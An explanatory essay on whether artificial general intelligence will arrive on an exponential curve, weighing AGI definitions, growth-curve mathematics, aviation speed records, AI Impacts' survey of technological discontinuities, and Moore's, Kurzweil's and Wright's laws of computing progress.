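# Will AGI arrive on an exponential curve, and should it be the goal of AI research?

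## What is claimed when people say AGI will arrive on an exponential curve?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. People usually contrast it with narrow systems, which engineers build for one task or field. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001 for a book by the computer scientist Ben Goertzel.

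Many people expect AGI to arrive at the end of an exponential curve, like the one they say computers followed. Some expect a sudden jump, and others think progress will flatten out first. People also disagree about whether researchers should try to build AGI or make narrower tools instead.

### Three kinds of definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic value is a possible measure of AGI, but an awkward one. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Position* that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. They add that it is unclear whether a system counts as AGI if it is technically able to do a job but legal or social obstacles keep it out of that job.

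Their own proposal, which Google DeepMind calls "Levels of AGI", grades systems by performance. A system is either narrow or general, and in each column it can reach one of five grades above plain software:

- emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- expert: at least the 90th percentile
- exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
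- superhuman: better than everyone

A general system receives a grade if it performs at that level on most non-physical tasks, whether or not anyone has deployed it. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT an "emerging AGI" and AlphaFold a superhuman narrow system. They think "competent AGI" is closest to what most earlier writers meant by "AGI", and they place OpenAI's threshold two grades higher, at "exceptional".

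The remaining approach starts from psychology. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition built from a century of ability tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses that the definition requires parity across the whole profile, so excellent mathematics cannot make up for a lack of long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since proposed a similar test of ten faculties that compares AI systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school.

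These choices can determine the answer before anyone looks at a trend. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the writer Robin Sloan's announcement that AGI had already arrived, on the grounds that language models are general where AlphaFold and its predecessors were not. By the psychological test, the leading model of a few months before was little more than halfway there. Forecast dates vary just as much with the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and RAND staff checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. For the "full automation of labor", a similar-sounding milestone, the median date was 2116.

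### Four shapes of growth

The forecast depends on the mathematical meaning of "exponential", which is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. In ordinary speech, the word often just means "fast". Here, x(t) is the quantity at time t and x₀ is its starting value.

Linear growth adds the same amount a in each period, so x(t) = x₀ + at. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time.

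An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling K. Its standard form, the logistic curve, is x(t) = K / (1 + b · 2^(−t/d)), where b = (K − x₀)/x₀ and d is now the doubling time only at the very beginning. Logistic growth accelerates until x reaches K/2, the inflection point, and then slows.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time. The standard case is hyperbolic growth, x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/T), which becomes infinite at the finite time T. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses this shape because of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The paper notes that in finite natural systems, friction usually bends such a curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity.

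Every curve in the table starts at 1. The exponential doubles every year, the S-curve has the same initial doubling time and a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbola has T = 10 years.

| Shape | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 + t | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Exponential, 2^t | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| S-curve, 100 / (1 + 99 · 2^(−t)) | 1 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 | 91.2 |
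| Hyperbolic, 10 / (10 − t) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite |

Early data are a poor guide to which curve a trend is following. In year 2 the S-curve is 3% below the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide, but by year 10 the exponential is eleven times higher. The hyperbola is the slowest of the four curves for eight years and then overtakes the other three.

### A steady curve is not a jump

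A discontinuity, or step change, is a sudden advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. If the exponential quantity in the table jumped from 16 to 16,384 overnight, it would gain ten years of doublings at once. Exponential growth has no such jumps. Its doubling time is the same in year 9 as in year 1, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Popular arguments confuse exponential growth with a sudden jump, which it can resemble. If a quantity doubles every year for ten years, about three quarters of its growth comes in the last two, so someone who looked only at the end would think it had jumped. Smooth growth can also have abrupt effects. A translation program that gets slightly better every month may have no buyers until its error rate falls below what publishers will tolerate, and then have many at once.

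These forecasts differ for anyone trying to prepare, though, because people can see an exponential coming if they measure the right quantity, while a discontinuity may give no warning in any quantity they measure. Sarma and colleagues therefore want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. Genewein and colleagues doubt that there will be one great step when human-level AGI appears. They think a series of large changes across science and technology may be a better description if progress keeps accelerating.

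### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the case for AGI on an exponential curve looks like this:

1. Past technologies grew exponentially or advanced in jumps.
2. Measures of AI now behave in the same way.
3. The growth will last long enough.
4. The quantities that people measure lead to AGI.

The "or" in the historical premise joins two patterns, smooth exponentials and jumps, that support different forecasts. A record of smooth exponentials would be a reason to extend AI's present curves, while a record of jumps would be a reason to expect surprises, which an extended curve leaves out. Someone who cites both patterns as support for one date is making two arguments that need separate evidence.

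The claim that AI is growing exponentially today needs to specify what is growing. Genewein and colleagues report that training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, has grown about fourfold a year for the largest training runs over the past decade. This input has therefore grown exponentially, but they leave open whether capability does too. Capability would grow exponentially if it rose in proportion to compute, but only linearly if each equal gain required multiplying compute by the same factor. Some measures of capability have a maximum, so they cannot grow exponentially for long. The psychological score roughly doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but another doubling would take it to 114%.

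What counts as "long enough" depends on the target. Every real growth process presumably has a ceiling, but this doesn't by itself refute the claim, as critics sometimes think it does. In the table's example, suppose AGI corresponds to a value of 50. The exponential reaches it after about 5.6 years and the S-curve after 6.6, so the ceiling delays AGI by about a year. If AGI corresponds to 150, the S-curve never reaches it. The result depends on where the ceiling lies relative to the target, and a stricter definition of AGI raises the target.

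The last premise is that the rising scores measure the right thing. An average can climb steadily while a necessary part does not improve at all. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total psychological score rose by 30 points while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero, and a system with a zero there cannot exceed 90% overall. Those scores date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

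The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, all four together would be about 41% likely. Even if the argument fails, AGI could still arrive soon, because a new method could produce it without any of these trends continuing.

### Goertzel's version and Novella's reply

Goertzel gave a well-publicised version of the argument at a conference in Panama City on 1 March 2024. According to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, he thought it plausible that human-level AGI was three to eight years away, most likely arriving in 2029 or 2030. In an interview with Koetsier, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he gave the same range for a machine with the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day", which is well above the median that "competent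 AGI" requires.

Goertzel cited three kinds of evidence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues for a general law of accelerating returns in technology, had used the exponential growth of other fields to predict AGI in 2029. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had improved a great deal within a few years. And Goertzel's own team was building OpenCog Hyperon, a framework that joins language models to other kinds of AI. Hyperon matters to his forecast because he does not believe that language models will become AGI by themselves. He therefore cannot predict AGI by extrapolating their progress alone, and needs Hyperon or something like it to make up the difference. He acknowledged that he "could be wrong". He also expected that an AGI able to rewrite its own code would soon make smarter successors, perhaps at a pace faster than even Kurzweil's exponential.

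Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and scepticism, answered six days later in The NESS's *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024). He described himself as a non-expert who follows the field closely. He argued that exponential growth in one technology at one time is not a general rule, since some technologies hit roadblocks or diminishing returns, and commercial air travel has not become faster in 50 years. He said we have to study each technology separately, and even that gives a roadmap only for a while. He found the Hyperon work the most persuasive of the three items because it at least concerns specific developments in AI. But he wrote that nobody knows whether joining many narrow systems would produce general intelligence or just a collection of narrow systems running side by side.

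Novella's airliner example is enough to refute the claim that all technology improves exponentially. It is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that AI is growing exponentially now and will continue to for some years. His own advice to study the technology itself is a better way to test that claim. He offers his alternative estimate of 20 to 30 years as a hunch. He also suspects that AGI will take longer than enthusiasts expect and then "probably happen fast and take us by surprise". He rejects the exponential rule but still expects something close to a jump, which is good evidence that expecting AGI to arrive suddenly doesn't require believing in that rule.

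The exchange remains unsettled because Goertzel's window runs from 2027 to 2032. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, he called a breakthrough to human-level AGI during 2026 "possible, not probable" and repeated that scaling up current language models probably won't produce it.

### Whether AGI should be the aim

Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that anyone should try to build AGI, because a forecast of where research is heading is not a reason to want it to go there. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept any given forecast can reach different decisions because they differ in values, options and tolerance for risk.

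AGI is nonetheless an explicit aim for some of the largest developers. OpenAI's charter commits the company to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and Morris and colleagues describe human-level intelligence as a "north-star goal" for many in the field since the Dartmouth conference of 1956. Some opponents of the goal find AGI too vague to aim at, others think narrow systems would be more useful, and others think it safer to build tool AI than agents. Tool AI answers, predicts or designs when asked and leaves decisions and actions to people, while agents pursue a goal through many steps of their own choosing. People can support the goal or oppose it for any of these reasons, whether they expect AGI by 2030 or in a century.

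The forecast may depend partly on people pursuing AGI as a goal. Genewein and colleagues attribute much of the recent growth in computing power for AI to investment, which they estimate has grown roughly 2.5-fold each year over the past decade. Many of the companies and backers spending that money do so because they want AGI. If enough of them came to want something else, the growth might not last long enough to reach AGI.

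## How did aviation progress, and how often do technologies jump?

Planes got faster for about sixty years. That trend, which includes Novella's airliners, ended partly because governments and airlines began to put other things first. Aviation is also a popular example of sudden progress, since only 66 years separate the Wright brothers' first flight from the Moon landing. The records are detailed enough to check both uses of aviation as an example, along with the premise that past technologies grew exponentially or advanced in jumps.

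### The airspeed record

Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first officially recognised airspeed record in Paris in 1906, at just under 26 mph. On 28 July 1976, two US Air Force officers flew an SR-71 Blackbird spy plane at 2,193 mph. Woolen's *SR-71 pilots, crew relive absolute speed record*, written for the Air Force, notes that the record for jets still stands.

The record grew 85-fold between the two flights, doubling every 11 years on average, but the doubling time kept changing. The table divides the official record at the two world wars and at 1955 and 1965, when the pace changed sharply. Exponential growth would give the same doubling time in every row.

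| Period | Record at start (mph) | Record at end (mph) | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | 26 | 127 | 3 years |
| 1913–1939 | 127 | 469 | 14 years |
| 1939–1955 | 469 | 822 | 20 years |
| 1955–1965 | 822 | 2,070 | 7 years |
| 1965–1976 | 2,070 | 2,193 | 135 years |
| Since 1976 | 2,193 | 2,193 | no growth |

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, treats the record as linear growth with a change of pace. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports only one discontinuity of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976. The group measures a jump by how many years early the progress came:

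size of jump = (new record − old record) / previous yearly gain − years since the old record

Up to 1955, the airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year. In March 1956, the test pilot Peter Twiss raised it from 822 to 1,132 mph in the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft. At the old rate, that 310 mph gain would have taken a little over 19 years. It took about half a year, which put the new record roughly 19 years ahead of the earlier trend.

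From then until 1965 the record rose by 129 mph a year, though that average seems to include Twiss's leap. Measured from his record, the gain was about 103 mph a year, still more than six times the old pace.

This history is hard to call both exponential and a jump. Twiss raised the record by less than half a doubling in 1956. If the record had been growing exponentially until then, that equals about four years of progress at the average doubling time since 1906, or about nine at the slower one since 1939, both short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. Supersonic flight also wasn't new, since Chuck Yeager had flown faster than sound in 1947. His flight didn't count toward these records because they cover only aircraft that take off under their own power, and a bomber had carried his rocket plane into the air.

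### Why planes stopped getting faster

In 1965 a forecaster could have extrapolated from ten years of very fast growth in the airspeed record. Linear growth of 129 mph a year would have put the record near 10,000 mph by 2026. Exponential growth, doubling every seven years, would have put it above 700,000 mph, many times the speed needed to leave the Earth. The record has not been broken since 1976, and 19FortyFive, a defence news site, describes it as unmatched by any crewed air-breathing aircraft as of 2026.

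Part of the explanation is physical. In air of a given density, drag rises roughly with the square of speed. Power is drag times speed, so flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power. Pilots can avoid some of this by flying higher, where the air is thinner, but heat is harder to avoid. When air at temperature T comes to rest against an aircraft, it heats up to

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where M is the Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound) and both temperatures are in kelvin. At the heights where jets cruise, the outside air is at about −56°C. An airliner at Mach 0.85 heats it to about −25°C, Concorde at Mach 2 to about 117°C, and the SR-71 at Mach 3.3 to about 415°C. Ordinary aircraft aluminium becomes too weak long before that. Lockheed therefore built more than 80% of the SR-71 from titanium, which, according to BoltFlight's *The SR-71 Blackbird*, was expensive,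 difficult to work with and required new fabrication techniques.

These limits apply only to practical jets. The X-15, a rocket plane, carried a pilot at 4,519 mph in 1967. The uncrewed X-43A reached 6,755 mph in 2004 with an engine that takes its oxygen from the air. Engineers could presumably have built a crewed jet somewhat faster than the SR-71, but as far as is publicly known, nobody has paid for one. 19FortyFive reports that by the late 1980s even the SR-71 faced growing scrutiny over its operating costs.

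Noise was also a problem for airlines. People on the ground hear a supersonic aircraft's shock wave as a boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, which left mostly ocean routes. Only two supersonic airliners have entered service, the Soviet Tu-144 and Concorde, and most passengers preferred cheaper tickets to faster flights. Interest in records faded too. AI Impacts notes that the fastest Atlantic crossing by a subsonic airliner, in 1979, used a 1965 aircraft, so somebody could probably have set that record years earlier.

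The effects of physics and demand on the plateau in speed are hard to separate, because heat and drag made speed expensive and buyers then declined to pay for it. The plateau looks like the top of an S-curve, but the ceiling is partly economic, and different buyers might have raised it. Newer airliners fly no faster than older ones, but they burn less fuel per passenger on the same route, which is what airlines wanted. A forecast in 1965 of continued improvement would have been right about aviation overall but wrong about speed within about a decade.

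### How planes took the Atlantic record

One aviation record did jump suddenly. Before 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years, and by 1909 the best averaged about 26 knots (30 mph). In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in around 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

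Planes themselves had improved much less abruptly. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of AI Impacts' findings, Grace (2020) attributes the jump to the minimum range needed to cross the ocean. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 mph, which liners did not match until 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, and AI Impacts would not have counted a jump. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to compete for the record.

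By 1909 the fastest planes flew at 48 mph, well above the speed of any liner, but the longest flight that year covered only 146 miles. Planes gained speed and range for another ten years without changing the Atlantic speed record. When their range reached 1,600 miles, they could cross the ocean, and the record jumped to reflect all their extra speed.

A record can jump even when the trends behind it are smooth. The record speed for crossing the Atlantic was set by the fastest liner until planes could fly 1,600 miles, and after that by the fastest liner or long-distance plane, whichever was faster. The record therefore jumped from the liner's speed to the plane's as soon as planes had the range. A longer crossing produces a later but larger jump, because planes have more time to pull ahead of ships before they can make the trip. The English Channel is only about 20 miles wide, and when Louis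 Blériot flew across it in 1909, ten years before Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic, he beat the boats by a much smaller margin.

Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7. According to Grace, early missiles of this type cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) equates the jump in transatlantic delivery speed to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate.

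Here the threshold, crossing the ocean, practically guaranteed a large jump in speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it cannot travel a long way slowly. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a stone thrown at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is √(gR/2). For 1,600 miles, this is about 7,000 knots, which matches Grace's figure. Even if rockets had improved in small steps for decades, the first one to cross the ocean would still have been much faster than any plane.

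Grace thinks that people could have predicted this jump, even though it wasn't foreseeable from the record for crossing the Atlantic. Anyone who followed rocket tests could see that rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and could estimate when rockets would be fast enough to reach another continent. People could also have seen the 1919 jump coming, because several teams were openly preparing to fly the ocean for a cash prize from the Daily Mail. AGI may or may not lie behind a threshold like this, but where such a threshold exists, forecasters should watch the quantity that is approaching it.

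### AI Impacts' search for jumps

The Atlantic crossing and the R-7 are two of the discontinuities that AI Impacts found in the history of technology. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas (Grace's summary gives both 37 and 38). It called a jump "moderate" if it equaled 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, "large" if it equaled more than 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear and the new point clearly broke from it. Ten events produced large, robust jumps.

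| Event | Measure | Years of progress gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 |
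| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of transatlantic weapon delivery | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Nuclear weapons made the biggest jump on this list. Over about a thousand years, chemists had improved explosives from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Grace suggests several features that may have contributed. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which provided a far denser source of energy. By the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale, and the Manhattan Project spent around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material,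 called the critical mass. The size of the jump depends on the measure, since AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made a given explosion cheaper.

Nuclear weapons were also unusual because the first ones worked well. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) argues that the first version of a new technology is almost always bad. Alcock and Brown's transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after three weeks, and it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. A jump in a record can therefore come years before the technology is of much use.

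Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year. These jumps supplied 14% of the progress in an average trend, because a single one could equal centuries of ordinary improvement. The other 86% came from gradual advances and from jumps that were smaller or less clear. In the trends that had at least one large, robust jump, such jumps supplied 38% of the progress.

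Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Examples include the airspeed record and the record for the warmest superconductor, which rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. If the link is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

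Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions in both directions. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Korzekwa gives computer hardware as a counterexample to the idea that big inventions speed up progress, because it has kept improving smoothly while engineers replaced one underlying technology with another.

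### How much the figures depend on choices

The 32% figure is weak evidence about technologies in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. AI Impacts (2019) warns that the sample is probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities. The group treats its figures as a loose upper bound, although it may also have missed some jumps in trends it followed for only part of their history.

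The sample is also uneven. Four of the ten events come from records for crossing the Atlantic, where the ocean sets the threshold. Features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind per trend, while the remaining measures averaged 0.7. Few people want a big ship for its own sake, and one determined engineer can build an enormous one without improving shipping. The Great Eastern, for example, lost money for years and never filled its holds. Measures closer to what people want seem to improve more smoothly, which makes the jumps look less important than their number suggests.

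The researchers' choice of curve can also create or remove a jump. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola, which fits the earlier data better. AI Impacts found no jumps in the land speed record when it fitted one straight line, and four when it used several. The size of the Atlantic flight's jump depends on the curve too. The 351-year figure implies that ships had been gaining a little over 0.2 knots a year, but Korzekwa says that steamships took about 50 years to double their crossing speed. If speeds grew exponentially at that rate, the flight's fourfold gain would equal about a century of progress, near the border between "moderate" and "large".

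Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields, where ten years can bring a thousandfold gain. AI Impacts included two AI trends, chess program ratings and image recognition errors, and found no ten-year jump in either. This is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth, especially for image recognition, where the earlier trend covered only two years.

### Sempere's survey

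Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, because he thought its editors were probably not thinking about jumps when they compiled it. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged for himself whether it had jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", a rate of 24%. He guessed that a third of those, or 4 in 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and rounded this to about 10%. For a technology that does have such a jump, he put the chance of it happening in any given year at about 1%.

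Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, uses a better sample than AI Impacts but worse measurements. He had no numerical test for a jump, and he admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. He counts aviation as a big jump and credits the Wright brothers, whom he describes as "more analytical and capable than any before them". AI Impacts found no jump in airspeed until 1956. Both can be right, since the arrival of powered flight was a big change, but there were no earlier powered flights from which to draw a trend.

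A member of the AI Impacts team replied that some of Sempere's categories are very broad. Robotics, for instance, contains many technologies, so at least one may well have jumped even if jumps are rare. The rate for a single technology would then be lower than his figures suggest. The team had investigated eight of his cases and confirmed large, robust jumps in three. Sempere took this as evidence that his guess of one third was about right, though eight cases are too few to be sure.

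Another commenter thought the distinction almost useless for AI, because with enough hindsight researchers can make nearly anything look continuous on some graph. The commenter wanted to know instead whether a change seemed sudden to the people it affected. Progress in European shipbuilding, for example, may have looked smooth in Europe but very sudden to the Aztecs. This is a reasonable point about consequences, but a forecaster still needs to know whether a smooth graph existed beforehand, because it could have given a warning.

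Sempere's percentages also cover a technology's whole history. A jump exactly when AI reaches human level is a narrower event, so its starting probability should be lower unless there is a particular reason to expect a jump at that point. Sempere raised his estimate for AI to about 30% over the technology's lifetime, and said he had not done so "in a principled way".

### What aviation supports

Aviation gives little support to the idea that technologies normally grow exponentially. Its best-known record had no steady doubling time. The record stopped rising half a century ago, soon after its fastest decade since the First World War, and may never rise again. Computing is a better precedent for long, steady exponential growth, which successive technologies sustained.

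The case for jumps is stronger but limited. Jumps do happen, and the Atlantic flight shows that ordinary, gradual engineering can produce one. But even in a sample chosen to contain jumps, large, clear ones accounted for only about a seventh of progress. This history suggests that AI will advance mostly through gradual improvement, with some chance of a jump, but it can't be used to predict when one would happen. Estimating the dates of the 1919 and 1957 jumps in advance would have meant measuring how far planes could fly and how fast rockets were going.

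## Why did computing keep improving exponentially for so long?

Unlike the airspeed record, the number of transistors on a chip doubled at a fairly steady rate for about half a century. This was possible because transistors could shrink a very long way before reaching physical limits, companies put more research into each doubling than into the one before, and buyers kept paying for the results.

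### What Moore's law measured

In 1965 Gordon Moore, research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips was doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten more years, putting about 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. He had only four data points, according to *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017). In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, and engineers roughly kept that pace for decades. Transistor counts grew more than ten-million-fold in under fifty years.

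Moore's law concerns how many transistors fit on a chip, so it doesn't directly measure speed or usefulness. The often-quoted 18-month doubling time comes from Intel executive David House, who was talking about performance. For a long time the difference hardly mattered, because smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper.

Brooks explains that circuits could keep shrinking for so long because a digital circuit only has to detect whether a charge is present. The number of electrons in that charge can be halved repeatedly without changing the result, until so few remain that quantum effects interfere. Aircraft designers couldn't shrink planes in the same way, because a plane half the size carries fewer passengers.

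### What stopped in the mid-2000s

Smaller transistors were faster because of a relationship that Robert Dennard of IBM recognised in 1974. The power a circuit uses is roughly

P = CV²F

where C is its capacitance (the charge it moves per volt), V is the voltage and F is the clock frequency, the number of steps it takes per second. Suppose engineers make a transistor 30% shorter and narrower and lower its voltage by 30%. Its capacitance also falls by 30%, V² falls by about half, and the clock can run about 40% faster. The transistor now uses half the power in half the area. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run 40% faster without getting any hotter.

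By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size without letting too much current leak through transistors that were supposed to be off, and faster clocks would have overheated the chips. The fastest desktop processors ran at just under 4 GHz in 2004 and at about 6 GHz twenty years later. Energy efficiency also improved more slowly. Computations per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1950s, but only every 2.6 years after 2000.

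As transistor counts kept rising, chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip and to build specialised chips such as graphics processors, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. Doing many calculations at once suits neural networks, since training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, but it does little for a program whose steps have to happen in order.

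The date when the exponential ended therefore depends on the measure. Clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in about 2004. Transistor counts fell behind the pace of Moore's law from around 2010, and people in the industry still disagree about whether the law is over. In 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, considered it dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, did not. Both had a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells specialised chips and Intel built its business on shrinking transistors.

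### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that Moore's law was only the latest part of a much longer trend. He plotted 49 "famous" calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. They ranged from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, through relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors, to integrated circuits. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

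Kurzweil's central idea is that each technology follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over as the old one approaches its limit, so computing as a whole keeps improving exponentially. He counted four such transitions in computing. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips.

He also proposed a mechanism, which is that better computers help people to design better computers. In his model, computing power V is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

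V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Kurzweil also assumes that spending on computers grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise. His model depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge never has diminishing returns. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to its square root, for example, it would eventually grow only with the square of time, much slower than any exponential.

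Critics object that Kurzweil's choice of milestones creates the curve. The objection is strongest against the broad version of his law, whose milestones run from the first cells through the Cambrian explosion and the wheel to the World Wide Web, with shorter and shorter gaps. People know recent history in more detail, so they list more of it. Anyone who picks one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on will also find that the gaps shrink towards the present, just as a scholar doing the same in 1500 would have found them shrinking towards 1500.

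His computing chart is better evidence because people can measure calculations per dollar. He still chose which machines to include, but other researchers have also found that information technology improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

Even so, the law can't be used to predict when the next technology will arrive, or whether one will. Jets replaced propellers, but no faster technology has replaced jets for carrying passengers. Kurzweil forecast that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. A leading graphics card of that time cost about $1,600 and performed about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, roughly 400 times fewer per dollar than he had forecast. Even with the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use, it fell short by a factor of tens. Computing had continued to improve, but without the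 acceleration he expected.

### Wright's law

Another explanation for falling costs began with aeroplanes. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that they became cheaper as factories made more of them. He was studying better ways to manufacture a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, so his planes could get cheaper without getting any faster. Wright's law is

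C = aQ^(−b)

where C is the cost of one unit, Q is the total number made so far, a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly producers learn. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, for example, every doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%.

Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, however much anyone makes. This sounds like a very different claim, but the two are equivalent if production grows exponentially. Suppose total production doubles every d years, so that Q = Q₀ · 2^(t/d). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

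C = a(Q₀ · 2^(t/d))^(−b) = C₀ · 2^(−bt/d)

where C₀ = aQ₀^(−b) is the cost at the start. Cost now falls exponentially in time and halves every d/b years. With b = 0.32 and production doubling every three years, it halves about every nine years. Someone who saw only the costs could not tell whether experience or the calendar had driven them down.

The two laws give different predictions when production stops growing exponentially. If the factories in this example held their yearly output constant, the next halving would take about 33 years and the one after that about 290. Under Moore's law, each halving would still take nine years.

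### Testing the laws on other technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. For each technology, they fitted each law to the data up to a past year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. Forecast accuracy varied only about a tenth as much between laws as between technologies.

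The test could not show which law was right, because total production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), had the same problem. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

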